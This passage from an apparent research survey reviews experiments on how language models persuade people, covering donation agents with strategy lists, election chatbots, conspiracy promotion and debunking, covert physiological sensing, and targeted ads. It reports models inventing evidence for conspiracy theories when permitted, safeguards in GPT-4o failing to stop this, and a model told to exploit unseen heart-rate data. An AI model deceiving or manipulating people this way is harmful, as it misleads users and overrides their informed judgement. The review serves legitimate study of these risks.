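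The swaps would also show whether partial fit helps. If fit matters, belief should fall further among people who happen to receive an answer to reasons much like their own than among people who receive an answer to completely different ones. This comparison could mislead, because people with common reasons are more likely to receive a close match and may also be easier to persuade.

The required sample size is feasible. In *Just the Facts*, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 21 points. By the usual formula, the experiment would need about 260 people per group if fit accounted for half of the single message's 10-point effect, and about 1,050 per group if it accounted for a quarter.

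A whole conversation is harder to swap between participants, because a model that ignored a participant's replies and sent messages meant for someone else would soon stop making sense. Researchers could instead have people read a stranger's complete transcript, but comparing them with people who had their own conversation would not separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of taking part, so both groups would have to read transcripts. For the tailored version, a second model could play the participant, using the reasons the participant had written down, and the participant would then read that conversation.

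For the HPV trial, researchers would only need to change one line of the prompt. One chatbot would receive the parent's top-rated reason, another a reason the parent had rated as unimportant, and a third no reason. Parents could still correct the chatbot by saying what really worried them, so the experiment would measure the value of knowing the concern at the start. Knowing it early could matter more than it did in the longer political conversations, because parents would have only three minutes to talk.

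## Donation agents given a list of strategies

A chatbot that knows nothing about a person can still vary its technique during a conversation, for example by asking a question first and appealing to sympathy later. Most of the strategy prompts in the study of 77,000 people told a model to use only one technique. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2025) instead gave GPT-4o a list of strategies and had it choose from the list before every message. Their agents (chatbots that pursue a goal) asked simulated people to donate to the charity Save the Children.

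### Ten strategies from human conversations

The agents' shorter list comes from the PersuasionForGood dataset. To create it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019, *Persuasion for Good*) paired online workers for 1,017 conversations and randomly made one of each pair the persuader. The persuader had some tips on technique and tried to get the other worker to give part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. Both then privately entered a donation amount, and 54% of those being persuaded gave something.

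Research assistants labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations. The last column shows each strategy's share of the sentences that used one.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or an objective source | 30% |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate and how much | 14% |
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence that a donation helps | 13% |
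| Emotional appeal | Arouses sympathy, anger or guilt | 9% |
| Task-related question | Asks what the person thinks or expects | 7% |
| Source-related question | Asks whether they know the charity | 6% |
| Personal question | Asks about their experience, such as past donations | 6% |
| Self-modelling | Promises to donate too | 6% |
| Foot in the door | Asks for a small amount first | 5% |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving or receiving | 4% |

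Nozue and colleagues also made a list of 31 strategies, with help from ChatGPT and Claude. It covers the original ten, some under new names, and adds techniques such as setting a deadline, mentioning how many others have donated, or asking for too much and then settling for less.

### Naming a strategy before replying

One agent had no list of strategies. Its prompt described the charity, included the conversation so far and asked for one short, persuasive sentence. Two agents had the short list and two had the long one. In each pair, one agent's list had only the strategies' labels, and the other's also described each strategy.

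For each message, the agents with lists used a procedure called proactive chain-of-thought. The model first wrote an analysis of the conversation, then completed a preset sentence naming the appropriate strategy, and finally wrote its one-sentence reply. If someone said they had never heard of Save the Children, for instance, the model might choose a credibility appeal and explain where the charity works. The agents had no profiles of the people they talked to, but this procedure let them respond to what each person said.

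GPT-4o also played the persuadees, using the profiles of 300 real people from PersuasionForGood. Each simulated person started at one of five levels of willingness, from very keen to explicitly unwilling. After every turn, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, was asked ten times whether the persuadee would donate, and answered for the persuadee. The agent succeeded if, within ten turns, most of the ten answers were a clear yes.

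The main experiment was in Japanese, and Nozue and colleagues repeated it in English:

| Agent | Success, Japanese | Success with people not already keen, Japanese | Success, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.3% | 25% | 43.7% |
| 10 strategies, labels only | 76.0% | 58% | 51.3% |
| 10 strategies with descriptions | 70.7% | 50% | 43.7% |
| 31 strategies, labels only | 83.0% | 70% | 51.0% |
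| 31 strategies with descriptions | 83.3% | 73% | 60.3% |

The middle column leaves out the 129 people who were keen or very keen to donate at the start. Nearly all of them agreed to donate whichever agent they talked to, so most of the difference between the agents comes from the other 171 people.

In Japanese, the short list of labels raised success by 20.7 percentage points (a rough interval is 13 to 28). But the agent without a list also skipped the analysis, so the gain may come from thinking before replying and not from the strategies. A fairer comparison would include an agent that analyses the conversation and names its own strategy, which Nozue and colleagues didn't test. Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues built a chatbot that generates its own strategies in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*.

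The comparison between the two lists of labels is cleaner, because both agents did the analysis. The agent with the long list did 7 points better in Japanese (1 to 13) and no better in English.

### How descriptions changed the choices

Adding descriptions left the available strategies the same but changed which ones the agents chose. These are the shares of turns in the Japanese experiment:

| Strategy | 10, labels | 10, described | 31, labels | 31, described |
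|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 48.8% | 28.1% | 28.2% | 24.7% |
| Foot in the door | 22.1% | 14.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Credibility appeal | 6.3% | 18.9% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Logical appeal | 3.9% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 12.7% |
| Source-related question | 0.6% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
| Personal question | 0.1% | 0.4% | 17.1% | 0.0% |

When given only the strategies' labels, the short-list agent made an emotional appeal in nearly half of its turns. Emotional appeals made up only 9% of the human persuaders' persuasive sentences. When the list also described the strategies, the agent made emotional appeals in 28.1% of its turns, and it more often asked about the charity and cited the charity's record.

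Without descriptions, the long-list agent asked about one personal question per conversation (17.1% of turns, in conversations that averaged about six turns). When it was given descriptions, it stopped asking personal questions and instead asked, about once per conversation, whether the person knew the charity. A personal question is a natural way to discover a concern, but success was practically the same, so it had no visible advantage, at least with simulated people.

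The percentages are based on how the agents labeled their own messages. A message labeled "credibility appeal" may also be emotional, and a description may change the label more than the content of the message.

### Variety and success

Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If *p*(*s*) is the share of turns in which the agent uses strategy *s*, then:

entropy = − sum over *s* of [ *p*(*s*) × log₂ *p*(*s*) ]

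effective number of strategies = 2 to the power of the entropy

An agent that uses four strategies equally often has an entropy of 2 and an effective number of 4. If it uses one strategy 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the effective number is about 1.2.

In Japanese, the effective numbers were about 4.5 for the short list of labels, 6.7 for the short list with descriptions, 7.3 for the long list of labels and 7.9 for the long list with descriptions. So agents with three times as many options made only slightly more varied choices. (Nozue and colleagues also report entropies below 0.2 for the long-list agents when they count unused strategies. These figures can't be right, because an unused strategy adds zero to the sum and can't lower it.)

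Agents that used a wider variety of strategies did not reliably succeed more often. In Japanese, descriptions raised the short-list agent's effective number of strategies from 4.5 to 6.7, but its success fell by 5.3 points. That fall alone could be due to chance, but the agent's success also fell by 7.7 points with descriptions in English, so the descriptions probably did reduce it. Nozue and colleagues suspect that the descriptions, which they took from Wang and colleagues, were not suitable instructions for an agent. In English, the long-list agent's effective number was 9.2 with or without descriptions, yet its success was 9.3 points higher with them.

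The extra strategies in the long list may not explain its success either. Strategies with no counterpart in the short list made up only about 13% of turns with labels and 10% with descriptions. The new names and descriptions of the old strategies could have mattered as much as the extra strategies.

By the same formula, the human persuaders used about eight of their ten strategies. This figure pools hundreds of people, so it could be this high even if each person had one favourite technique, as long as the favourites differed. It therefore doesn't show that a typical person was more versatile than GPT-4o.

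### How much the simulated donors can tell us

The best agent persuaded half of the simulated people who were explicitly unwilling to donate at the start, within ten one-sentence messages. Like the simulated persuadees in Liu and colleagues' tests, they may be too easy to persuade. Nozue and colleagues first instructed them to resist, but dropped the instruction because it made their replies repetitive. The same model played both sides, which may also have made the simulated people unusually receptive to the agent's arguments.

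The difference between languages is another reason for caution. The best agent persuaded 83.3% of the simulated people in Japanese and 60.3% in English. Their profiles and starting willingness were the same in both experiments, so the 23-point gap reflects how GPT-4o behaves in each language. The gap is larger than most of the differences between agents.

In the conversations that Wang and colleagues labelled, roughly four in ten of the persuadees who agreed to donate gave nothing.

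Two human annotators compared 300 pairs of simulated conversations from the agent given the long list of strategies with descriptions and the agent given the short list with labels. They preferred the long-list agent 72.5% of the time, but they agreed only moderately and were rating persuasion aimed at someone else. They also complained that the agent repeated itself and pressed its suggestions without enough regard for the other person's point of view.

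One failed conversation illustrates this complaint. When the agent suggested giving $1, the persuadee answered that they were being careful with money and couldn't consider it. The agent changed its strategy without addressing this concern, later asking them to imagine their dollar bringing hope to a child in a war. According to Nozue and colleagues, many of the failed conversations consisted only of emotional appeals and small requests.

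### The same lists on other subjects

Nozue and colleagues also tested three of the agents on 1,000 situations from 35 areas of life, such as education, travel and health. Each agent wrote the next message in an existing conversation, and OpenAI's o3 model judged which message was better. The agent given the long list with descriptions beat the agent given the short list with labels in 35.1% of cases, lost in 25.7% and tied in the rest.

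In 327 cases, the long-list agent used a strategy that the short list lacked. It won 35.2% of these and lost 29.4%. Nozue and colleagues take this as confirmation that the added strategies work, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. In the other 673 cases, the agent used only strategies with a counterpart in the short list, and the published figures imply that it won about 35% and lost 24%. Its advantage was therefore at least as large without the new strategies.

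The long-list agent's opening messages lost 47.7% of comparisons with the short-list agent's and won 24.1%. The long-list agent nearly always opened with a question, while the short-list agent started persuading immediately. Judging only the opening message puts questions at a disadvantage, because their benefit comes later, when the persuader uses the answer. But some questions were pointless, such as one in a scenario about a surprise party that asked for information the agent already had.

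### What models do without a list

Nobody classified the strategies used by the agent without a list, so the donation study can't show whether a list widens or narrows the range of strategies GPT-4o would otherwise use. Other studies have classified the strategies models use without being given a list.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations in which users asked five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about marketing, politics, mental health or general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, then identified up to three of 40 persuasion techniques in each reply. When the prompt didn't mention persuasion, 68.9% of replies contained a logical appeal and 34.3% framed the matter in a particular way. The models used 35 of the 40 techniques at least once, but used some far more often than others.

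When instructed to persuade, the models used the already common techniques more often. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies and framing to about 53%, while invitations to reflect fell from about 21% to 3.7%. The prompt also told the model that it was an expert in simplifying complex information, which may itself have encouraged logical explanation. The technique labels are approximate, since only about 58% matched human experts' labels.

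The donation agent given ten strategy labels used logical appeals in under 4% of turns. GPT-4o may have avoided them because of the list, because the subject was suffering children, or because the one-sentence limit left little room for an argument. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also found that persuading models mostly relied on evidence, credibility and impact.

The simulated users in *Spontaneous Persuasion* replied in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or telling an anecdote, but their style hardly affected which techniques the models used. The models may still have responded to what users said, since the same technique can address different concerns. The topic mattered much more than the style. On mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

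A model can also use many techniques while making few different arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 essays by people on 195 questions from a *New York Times* debate series with essays by five leading models. In the people's essays, 65.3% of the main arguments were unique within their debate, meaning that no other person's essay made substantially the same case. Only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, while some people instead discussed cultural differences or religious purification.

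Asking a model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Each model still found only about half of the arguments that people had made.

Kim and colleagues also gave models one writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, which is similar to personalising from a profile. When the same model wrote on behalf of different people with the same main argument, 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's own. The models' supporting points also tended to be general and cautious, whereas people more often named a particular case or remedy. This fits *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, in which GPT-4 mainly varied its presentation. However, Kim and colleagues measured variety, not persuasive effect, and some arguments may be widely used because they are good.

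### Whether the best strategy depends on the subject

Like tailoring, choosing between strategies helps only if different situations call for different ones. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen et al., 2025) tested this with language models as the listeners. One copy of a model tried to persuade another copy of a false statement, such as that the German writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. The persuader's prompt either suggested no strategy or specified one of 11 psychological strategies. The table shows how often the listener then gave the false answer. The figures for GPT-4o and the last column are approximate because they combine results for four types of statement.

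| Model | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy | Extra gain from the best strategy for each type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | Scarcity, 42% | Isolation from other information, 13% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | Repetition, 55% | Flattery, 34% | 0.9 points |
| Falcon 3 7B | 68% | Fluency, 76% | Isolation from other information, 59% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 19% | Fluency, 30% | Flattery, 7% | 0 points |

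Flattery did worse than using no strategy with all four models, and no technique was the best for every model. Ju and colleagues conclude that no single strategy suits every situation and that persuaders should adapt to the context.

Adaptation looks much less valuable in the paper's own results than this suggests. Fluency, which means making a claim easy to take in, worked better than using no strategy for every model and every type of statement. Using the best single strategy for a given model gained 8 to 13 points over no strategy, while switching strategy to suit the type of statement would have added less than 1 point. The four types (people, geography, culture and life) may be too broad, and a persuader that could pick the right strategy for each statement might gain more.

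Ju and colleagues tried to teach the three smaller models to make that choice by training them on pairs of successful and failed messages. In the most direct test of this training, with no strategy in the prompt, Llama's success rose by 1.3 points and Falcon's by 1.6, but Qwen's fell by 3.6. After training, all three still did worse when choosing for themselves than when the prompt named the best strategy.

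These listeners were models being persuaded to abandon a fact, so the results may not apply to people deciding what to do with their money. A technique may work on models because of how they process text, and repetition in particular could easily affect a person differently.

### Strategies and donations among real people

PersuasionForGood records real decisions, so it allows a rough check on how much strategies matter outside simulations. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) had three language models label all 10,600 turns by the human persuaders, using 41 strategies in 11 categories. The categories a persuader used explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether the other person donated.

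This is a weak test of each strategy, because persuaders used four or five in a typical conversation and most conversations contained the common ones. It also ignores how well persuaders carried out each strategy. Still, the result makes it seem unlikely that a good list of strategies could by itself raise success from 55% to 83% among real donors.

Wang and colleagues hoped to learn which strategies work best on which people. Among 252 persuadees, emotional appeals were associated with more donations from extraverts, and personal questions with more donations from neurotic people. But ten strategies and 23 psychological measures make 230 combinations, so a few associations would appear by chance, and they advise against reading much into these results.

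Two individual strategies stood out in the full set of conversations. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations in which the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, compared with 56.0% of the rest. They donated in 72.2% of the 72 conversations in which the persuader offered something in return, compared with 52.2% of the rest.

Persuaders were not assigned these strategies at random, and probably chose them partly based on how the conversation was going. Petrova and colleagues' example of offering something in return begins "That's great!", which suggests that the other person had already shown willingness. Persuaders may often have used guilt as a last resort. Only 15.6% of people donated when guilt first appeared late in a conversation, compared with 45.9% when it appeared early. The rate for early guilt was not significantly below the rate in conversations without guilt.

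## Instructions to avoid facts, stay accurate or use personal data

Researchers can randomly assign instructions to a language model and compare the results. They have tested an instruction to avoid facts this way. Tests of instructions to stay accurate or to use personal data are harder to interpret, because in each case the prompts differed in two ways at once.

### Election conversations with and without facts

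In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for one of two candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants first rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote why it mattered and what they thought of the candidates' positions. The model received all of this and argued for a randomly chosen candidate for three rounds. The researchers instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, to use analogies, and to address the participant's concerns.

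According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But the instructions in the American experiment described the AI as neutral, and participants learned its real task only afterwards.

In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who had talked to opposing models, without a control group that talked about something else, so the gap between them combines the effects of two persuaders. Among 2,306 Americans choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the gap was 2.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). In Canada and Poland it was about 10 points, or about 5 per candidate. The American gap may have been smaller because people had little left to learn about Trump. It was about 3.8 points when the Americans discussed a policy and 2.0 when they discussed a personal quality, such as integrity.

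A smaller experiment, on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, did have a control group, in which a model argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of legalisation who talked to a model in favour of it ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those in the control group. The experiment included only 99 of these opponents, and the interval around the estimate runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points.

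An earlier version of the manuscript had only correlational evidence about technique. Conversations with more facts and more personalised replies were more persuasive. A referee objected, in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that observing which strategies a model uses doesn't show which ones work, and asked for randomly assigned strategy prompts. The Canadian and Polish experiments, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, had them:

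| Country | Prompt | Gap between opposing models | Difference from ordinary prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Ordinary | 10.0 | – |
| Canada | No facts | 4.2 | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) |
| Poland | Ordinary | 9.9 | – |
| Poland | No facts | 2.2 | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| Poland | Not personalised | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Poland | No advice on technique | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

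Telling the models to avoid facts reduced their persuasive effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. The model arguing for Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing Polish candidate, moved people 5.2 points towards him when it could use facts and 0.4 points when it couldn't.

### What the models did instead

The no-facts prompt told the models to stay general and rely on analogies and metaphors. One reply compared Mark Carney, the Canadian Liberal leader, to a captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a skilled gardener. Two other models rated the conversations for 27 strategies and found less evidence, less encouragement to think critically and fewer answers to likely objections in the fact-free ones.

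Besides facts, the prompt forbade counterevidence, critical thinking and any persuasion based on reasons, and it left out the ordinary prompt's instruction to address concerns. As in the no-facts version of *Just the Facts*, the models could therefore hardly answer people's concerns. To measure what facts contribute, an experiment would need to let the model reason freely from what the person has said but forbid it to add factual claims of its own.

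The models told to avoid facts still had the person's chosen issue, preference and written reasons. They could acknowledge those reasons warmly, but their effect was only about 2 points per candidate in Canada and 1 in Poland. Knowing what someone cares about seems to help little if the persuader can't say anything substantial about it.

### Conversations that ignored the person

The non-personalised prompt in Poland is unusual because it removed both profile personalisation and most of the model's responsiveness. The model did not receive the participant's preference, issue or reasons. It was instructed to acknowledge each message briefly and then return to arguments for a general audience, without adjusting to the person's questions or reactions. The conversations contained less personalisation, storytelling and rapport building.

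This model was only 16% less persuasive than the ordinary one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The correlations in the earlier manuscript had suggested that both facts and personalised replies help, but random assignment clearly confirmed only the benefit of facts.

The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from responding to people. The loss per candidate was about 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.4. In the study of 77,000 people, conversations were about 3 points more persuasive than single messages. Responding to people could explain nearly all of that advantage or none of it, although the Polish estimate suggests it explains only a small part.

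Effects on turnout were inconsistent. With the ordinary prompt, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the centrist-liberal candidate, said they were 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking to the model promoting him than after talking to the one promoting his opponent, Karol Nawrocki. This difference disappeared when the model did not personalise. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the non-personalised model did better than the ordinary one, though not significantly.

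### Permission to invent evidence

The ordinary prompt asked for facts, but the models' claims were not always correct. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made less accurate claims in all three countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, accuracy was about 22 points lower for the model arguing for Trump than for the one arguing for Harris, 6 points lower for Nawrocki's than for Trzaskowski's, and 2 points lower for Pierre Poilievre's than for Carney's. In Canada and Poland, the less accurate models persuaded people about as well as the more accurate ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the experiments, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

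In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to be accurate. The 3,996 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence that it was true between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, starting from the participant's description. In most of the experiments, the prompt explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence.

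| Model and instruction | People | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, may invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, may invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, must be accurate | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

GPT-4o's usual safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was assigned to do so. Telling the model to be accurate reduced its effect when promoting the theories by about 7 points, or 62%. The effect of debunking fell by only about 2 points, with a rough interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 1. Another model, used as a fact-checker, rated only 2% of the theories as true, so an accurate persuader had far more true claims to use when arguing against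 them.

A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, gave newer models permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Claude made the fewest false claims of these three and raised belief the most. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

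The people in these experiments started without a firm view, and changing the minds of committed sceptics may be much harder. The effects of promotion were also easy to reverse. After the experiment with standard GPT-4o, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell to about 3 points below its starting level.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion rose by about 9 points, which was not quite significant for either model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they half believe.

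### How accuracy weakened the case for conspiracies

The instruction to be accurate worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, GPT-4o promoted the theory but raised belief by only roughly 7.6 points, 64% of its previous effect.

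By these figures, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory account for the other 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to those conversations, but the weaker arguments clearly mattered too. The division is approximate because the model probably complied more often when some accurate evidence supported the theory.

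Averaged over promotion and debunking, the conversations with GPT-4o contained about 12 relevant, checkable claims with or without the demand for accuracy. So the number of claims, which predicted persuasion fairly well in the political study, doesn't explain why GPT-4o became less persuasive, unless that number fell for promotion and rose for debunking.

Removing falsehoods may not explain the difference either. When standard GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, the most accurate quarter of its promotional conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly the average. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with true statements "paltering". For example, a model could list real cases of government secrecy and let the reader conclude that the government is hiding this as well. The demand for accuracy may have worked partly by making GPT-4o add context and admit weaknesses,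 which would weaken such an argument even when every claim is true. Alternatively, the most accurate conversations may have been about more plausible theories.

The test has two weaknesses. The new prompt required accuracy and no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence, so we can't tell how much each change contributed, or how GPT-4o would behave under a prompt that didn't mention accuracy. Costello and colleagues also recruited new participants for this test instead of randomly assigning people to one prompt or the other, and the new participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the previous experiment. But debunking worked about as well on both groups, so the younger group wasn't just harder to persuade in general.

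### Heart rate and an order to use it

A model can also be instructed to use personal information that someone never chose to give. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual-reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. GPT-4 Turbo received each measure's resting average and how much it had varied while the person listened and replied. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals.

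In a pilot test, five people supplied 63 remarks they had made when their heart rate was raised. The model replied to each remark under four conditions, and four researchers who didn't know the condition judged whether the reply was adapted to the speaker's emotion:

| What the model had | Judgements that found adaptation |
|---|---|
| Signals and the instruction to use them | 99.6% |
| Instruction only | 15.1% |
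| Signals only | 2.8% |
| Neither | 7.1% |

The signals had no visible benefit without the instruction. This is understandable, because a change in pupil size doesn't suggest an argument, and the prompt included no guidance on using it. The instruction alone had a small effect, perhaps because the model could infer some emotion from the words. But the judges looked for adaptation, and a reply can be adapted to an emotion the person doesn't have. The pilot did not test whether the model identified emotions correctly or whether its replies persuaded anyone.

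In the main experiment, 24 people each had four spoken conversations in which the model argued against their opinion. The model received the signals and the instruction in two of the conversations and neither in the other two. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through.

| Measure | Without sensing | With sensing | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness before disclosure (1 to 7) | 2.33 | 3.75 | +1.42 (0.66 to 2.17) |
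| Conversations in which people moved towards the model's position | 26% | 53% | +27 percentage points |
| Replies containing a question mark | 91.9% | 67.9% | −24.0 percentage points |

Only the first row is limited to the conversations before disclosure. Across all four, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the model's position on a seven-point scale, equivalent to 9.5 points out of 100 (interval 1 to 18). That would be more than 20 times the benefit of personal data in the study of 77,000 people, but an experiment with 24 participants is likely to exaggerate any effect it detects.

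After disclosure, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. People may have resisted once they knew about the sensing, but disclosure always came after the second conversation, so they may also have been tired or used to the model by then.

### Why the signals may not have mattered

In the main experiment, the signals and the instruction were always present or absent together. The extra persuasion could therefore have come from the person's real heart rate, or from the instruction to think about the person's state and choose a tone before replying, which would not require a headset. The donation agents in the previous section also analysed the conversation before replying, and it was also unclear whether the analysis or the list of strategies had helped.

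The change in style is another possible explanation. Without sensing, the model asked a question in nearly every reply, although its replies were limited to two sentences. With sensing, it made more direct statements, which people may have found more convincing. Wei and colleagues mention this explanation but could not test it.

The pilot separated the signals from the instruction, but it measured adaptation, not persuasion, so it can't settle the question. The instruction alone rarely produced adaptation that the judges noticed, but it could still have changed other features of the replies, such as the number of questions.

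A better experiment would give every model the same instruction and vary only the signals. Each person would have one conversation where the model receives their own signals and another where it receives somebody else's, which is a form of false personalisation. Comparing the two would show whether correct data matters. A third conversation, with neither signals nor instruction, would show what the instruction adds. Based on how much ratings varied in the original experiment, about 100 people would be enough to detect a half-point difference in rated persuasiveness between the first two conversations.

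Experiments with ordinary profiles can have the same problem. In the debates by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 received both a profile and an instruction to use it. The problem matters less if we only want to know whether a personalised system persuades better. But if the benefit comes from an instruction to think about the listener, a persuader could get that benefit without collecting any data.

### Facts about a patient but no set strategy

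In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) gave a model information but no instructions on how to use it. ChatGPT, running the old GPT-3.5 model, played a robot trying to persuade an elderly patient to attend physiotherapy. The patient always gave the same four replies: they weren't in the mood, they still weren't in the mood, their knee hurt, and they felt as if they had the flu.

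The researchers generated one dialogue for each of 14 settings. The simplest prompt contained only the robot's role and goal. Other prompts added an expressive or assertive personality, the patient's age (85) and former job as an administrative assistant, or the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy.

ChatGPT mostly relied on empathy and the benefits of physiotherapy, which it mentioned in nearly every dialogue whether or not the prompt described them. It stopped urging the patient to attend when they mentioned the flu. It used the personal facts in only some of the dialogues where it had them, for example by suggesting that the patient's job must have kept them busy and active. Age and occupation are easier to work into a conversation than changes in pupil size. This may explain why ChatGPT sometimes used personal facts without an instruction, while the signals alone had no visible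 effect on GPT-4 Turbo.

Twenty-seven observers then rated every message in five of the 14 dialogues, including on whether it would have convinced them in the patient's position. In two of the five, the prompt had given the robot a personality, which was expressive in one and both expressive and assertive in the other. Taken together, these two dialogues seemed more assertive and expressive, which in turn made them seem more persuasive, with a standardised indirect effect of 0.29. The patient's age and former job had an indirect effect of 0.12, but their estimated direct effect was slightly negative, so the total was only about 0.06. Information about the time of day and the benefits of physiotherapy had no significant effect.

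These results are weak evidence about personal data in general. Only one of the rated dialogues was based on the patient's age and job, so the effect of a lucky phrase in it could be mistaken for an effect of those facts. The observers were also not the patient, and all were far younger than 85. The link between assertiveness and persuasiveness is partly circular, because one of the four assertiveness questions asked whether the message was motivating.

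### Whether a set strategy gets in the way

Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that telling a capable model to use particular strategies could make it less persuasive than letting it adapt by itself. They did not test this, since none of their dialogues had a set strategy. The closest thing was an instruction to have a certain personality, which seemed to help.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the strategy. In the study of 77,000 people, models told to present facts were more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, while models told to use deep canvassing were less persuasive. In Poland, models that received the person's details but almost no advice on technique were slightly less persuasive than those given the usual advice, so the advice did not seem to be getting in the way. But that comparison is imprecise, and the advice was mild enough that both groups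 of models used similar strategies, apart from storytelling.

A proper test would randomly assign people who face a real decision, such as patients who often miss physiotherapy, to talk to one of three versions of the same model. One version would choose its own approach, and another would have to use whichever strategy had worked best on average in earlier conversations. Requiring a poor strategy instead would show only that bad advice is harmful.

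The third version would follow the sequence of strategies that the free model had chosen for a different patient. It would use the same techniques as the free model overall, but without fitting them to the patient. If the free model did better than this version, adaptation would be the likely reason. If the free model also did better than the version with the best fixed strategy, the hypothesis would be correct for that model and task.

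The researchers would need to record attendance as well as willingness to attend, and to count the facts in each version. If willingness had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjustment for people's earlier answers, as political attitudes do, detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 900 people per group.

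## Advertisements, online forums and everyday chatbot use

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far had signed up for a study and read a message or talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. The main exception was the Twitter/X users who received replies to their hateful posts. Outside a study, people can scroll past an advert or ignore a text. Tailoring could have more effect in these settings if it gets people's attention, or less if people stop reading before they notice it.

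### Personalised adverts on Meta's platforms

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran real adverts on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The adverts promoted a *Guardian* article about walking the GR20, a hard trail across Corsica. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model, all now several generations old, wrote versions for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or over. They tailored the text in three ways:

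- Linguistic adverts changed the tone or addressed the group directly. The one for older people began "Fellow adventurers (55+)".
- Conceptual adverts added themes that the article didn't contain, such as empowerment for women.
- Contextual adverts stressed the parts of the article that should suit the group.

GPT-4o scored the candidates, and the team used the highest-scoring one of each kind. Some were barely tailored. For example, the contextual adverts for men and for women both began "Escape the mental grind" and then praised the physical challenge.

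Each group's test also included a generic advert and one with no text, and all the adverts used the same picture. Meta showed each version to a separate part of the group in the UK for three days, with a budget of €20 a day. The outcome was engagement, meaning any interaction such as a like, comment, share or save. The table shows the percentage of people reached who engaged:

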